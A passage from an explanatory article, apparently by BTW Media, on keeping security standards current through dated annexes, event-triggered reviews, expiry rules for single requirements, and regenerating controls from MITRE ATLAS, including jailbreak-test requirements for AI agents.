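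Some earlier findings do fit the argument. The tax-data standard that Stevens and colleagues audited still required regular password changes after researchers had turned against the practice. Rahman and Williams found that 20 of NIST's 298 controls addressed nearly all the attack techniques that the full set did. Many of the other controls may still be worthwhile because they serve purposes that ATT&CK doesn't cover or provide a second layer of defence.

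An evaluator can put a limit on the risk of removing a control, even though they can't prove that it is unnecessary. For example, they can attack the same product with and without the control, using the same budget. If none of 300 independent attacks succeeds without it, the success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 1%, by the rule of three. The publisher can then weigh that risk against the cost of keeping the control. Each scheduled revision could include a few such tests, so that people who want to keep a control also have to produce evidence.

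### A stable core with dated annexes

A publisher can put objectives and definitions in a core document that rarely changes, and algorithms, attack lists and test budgets in annexes that it revises more often. The IETF did this for the encryption protocol IPsec by separating the list of recommended algorithms from the protocol. In 2025 it moved its recommendations for DNSSEC, which protects the internet's address system, into a public registry, where later standards can change an entry without replacing a whole document.

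NIST is trying something similar for AI. It is developing overlays that adapt the controls in SP 800-53 to AI systems and add to them where necessary. In September 2025, NIST said the overlays would address issues such as model integrity and the origin of data. It has also drafted a profile that applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI, and scheduled a workshop on the preliminary version for January 2026.

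The annexes need dates, and each certificate should name the edition that the laboratory used. Otherwise two products could hold the same certificate after passing different tests. Updating the annexes also can't help if the core is wrong. For example, a core document that assumes a chatbot only produces text will still be inadequate for an agent that makes payments.

### Reviews after an event

Publishers can't predict discoveries like the attack on SIKE when they set review dates. BTW Media therefore recommends setting a latest date for each review and listing events that would bring it forward, such as a new attack, a serious incident, or evidence that operators are bypassing a control. The publisher should also say in advance who has to open the review. If no one is responsible, the review might not happen, as was the case with the IETF's annual reviews.

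Certification schemes already publish some warnings between renewals. On 23 October 2026, for example, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* page carried a notice about three vulnerabilities in Citrix networking products. Users can learn about product flaws from such notices, but the notices don't change the standard, which may not be at fault.

Repeated tests could provide a more precise trigger. A publisher might open a review whenever the success rate of attacks on a preserved product rises by ten percentage points at the same budget. Each test needs enough attempts to avoid false alarms. With 100 attempts per test, a rise from 10% to 20% is only just distinguishable from chance.

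### Expiry dates for single requirements

NIST's transition dates for cryptography apply to particular algorithms and key lengths, so one part of a standard can end while the rest stays in force. The same method could work for other requirements, but an automatic end date is dangerous if the attack still works. BTW Media proposes deciding in advance what happens if nobody completes the review. A standard for AI agents might, for instance, include these rules:

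| Requirement | Latest review | Event that brings it forward | If nobody reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique password for each device | Five years | Attackers learn to predict the passwords | It stays in force |
| Minimum score in an adaptive jailbreak test | Six months | Attacks on a preserved product become more successful | It stays in force, and new certificates carry a warning |
| Temporary permission to use an old cipher | One year | Someone publishes a faster attack | The permission ends |

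The default depends on which mistake would do more harm. Keeping the password rule for too long does little harm, but an exception that never ends gives attackers a permanent way in.

Standards bodies can also weaken a requirement in steps. In its guidance for IPsec, the IETF expects an algorithm to pass through intermediate levels between mandatory and forbidden, which gives manufacturers time to adjust. For DNSSEC, the IETF sets separate requirements for creating signatures and checking them. This lets an operator stop signing with an old algorithm while other computers continue to check existing signatures. Ending both at once could leave the records with those signatures unprotected.

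### Regenerating rules from ATLAS

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (October 2026), Huang, Halak and Kang propose automating part of the revision. Their method starts from a fixed release of ATLAS and uses its links between attack techniques and mitigations. People map each mitigation to controls that an assessor can verify from files such as software inventories, test logs and access settings. The assessor scores each control from 0 to 3, and a program uses those scores to rate how feasible each technique would be against the system, also from 0 to 3.

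All the choices behind a rating, including the ATLAS release and the mapping, go into a policy file with a version number. When MITRE publishes a new release, the publisher of a standard could update the file and generate new rules. Rating the same unchanged product under the old and new rules would then show how much the new rules change its rating.

Huang and colleagues tried the method on five open-source AI projects. They raised the scores of a selected group of controls to the maximum and ran the assessment again. A combined index of feasibility and impact fell from 198 to 184 for KServe, a system for running AI models, and from 324 to 266 for the Cassava Example project. The worst rating for any technique didn't improve, because some techniques depended on controls outside the selected group. These tests changed the controls but kept the assessment policy fixed, so they don't show how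 well the rules would work after a series of ATLAS updates.

People would still have to do the hardest part of each update. When a new technique needs a new mitigation, someone has to decide which controls provide it and how much they help. If that mapping is wrong, the program will produce the same wrong answer every time, even though it records each step. The ratings also don't estimate how often attacks happen or succeed.

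Huang and colleagues also proved mathematically that strengthening a control can never make a technique's rating worse. This protects companies from getting a worse rating for an improvement, but it also means removing a control can never improve a rating. A publisher who regenerated a standard this way every month would keep up with new entries in ATLAS, but would need a separate process to find controls to drop.
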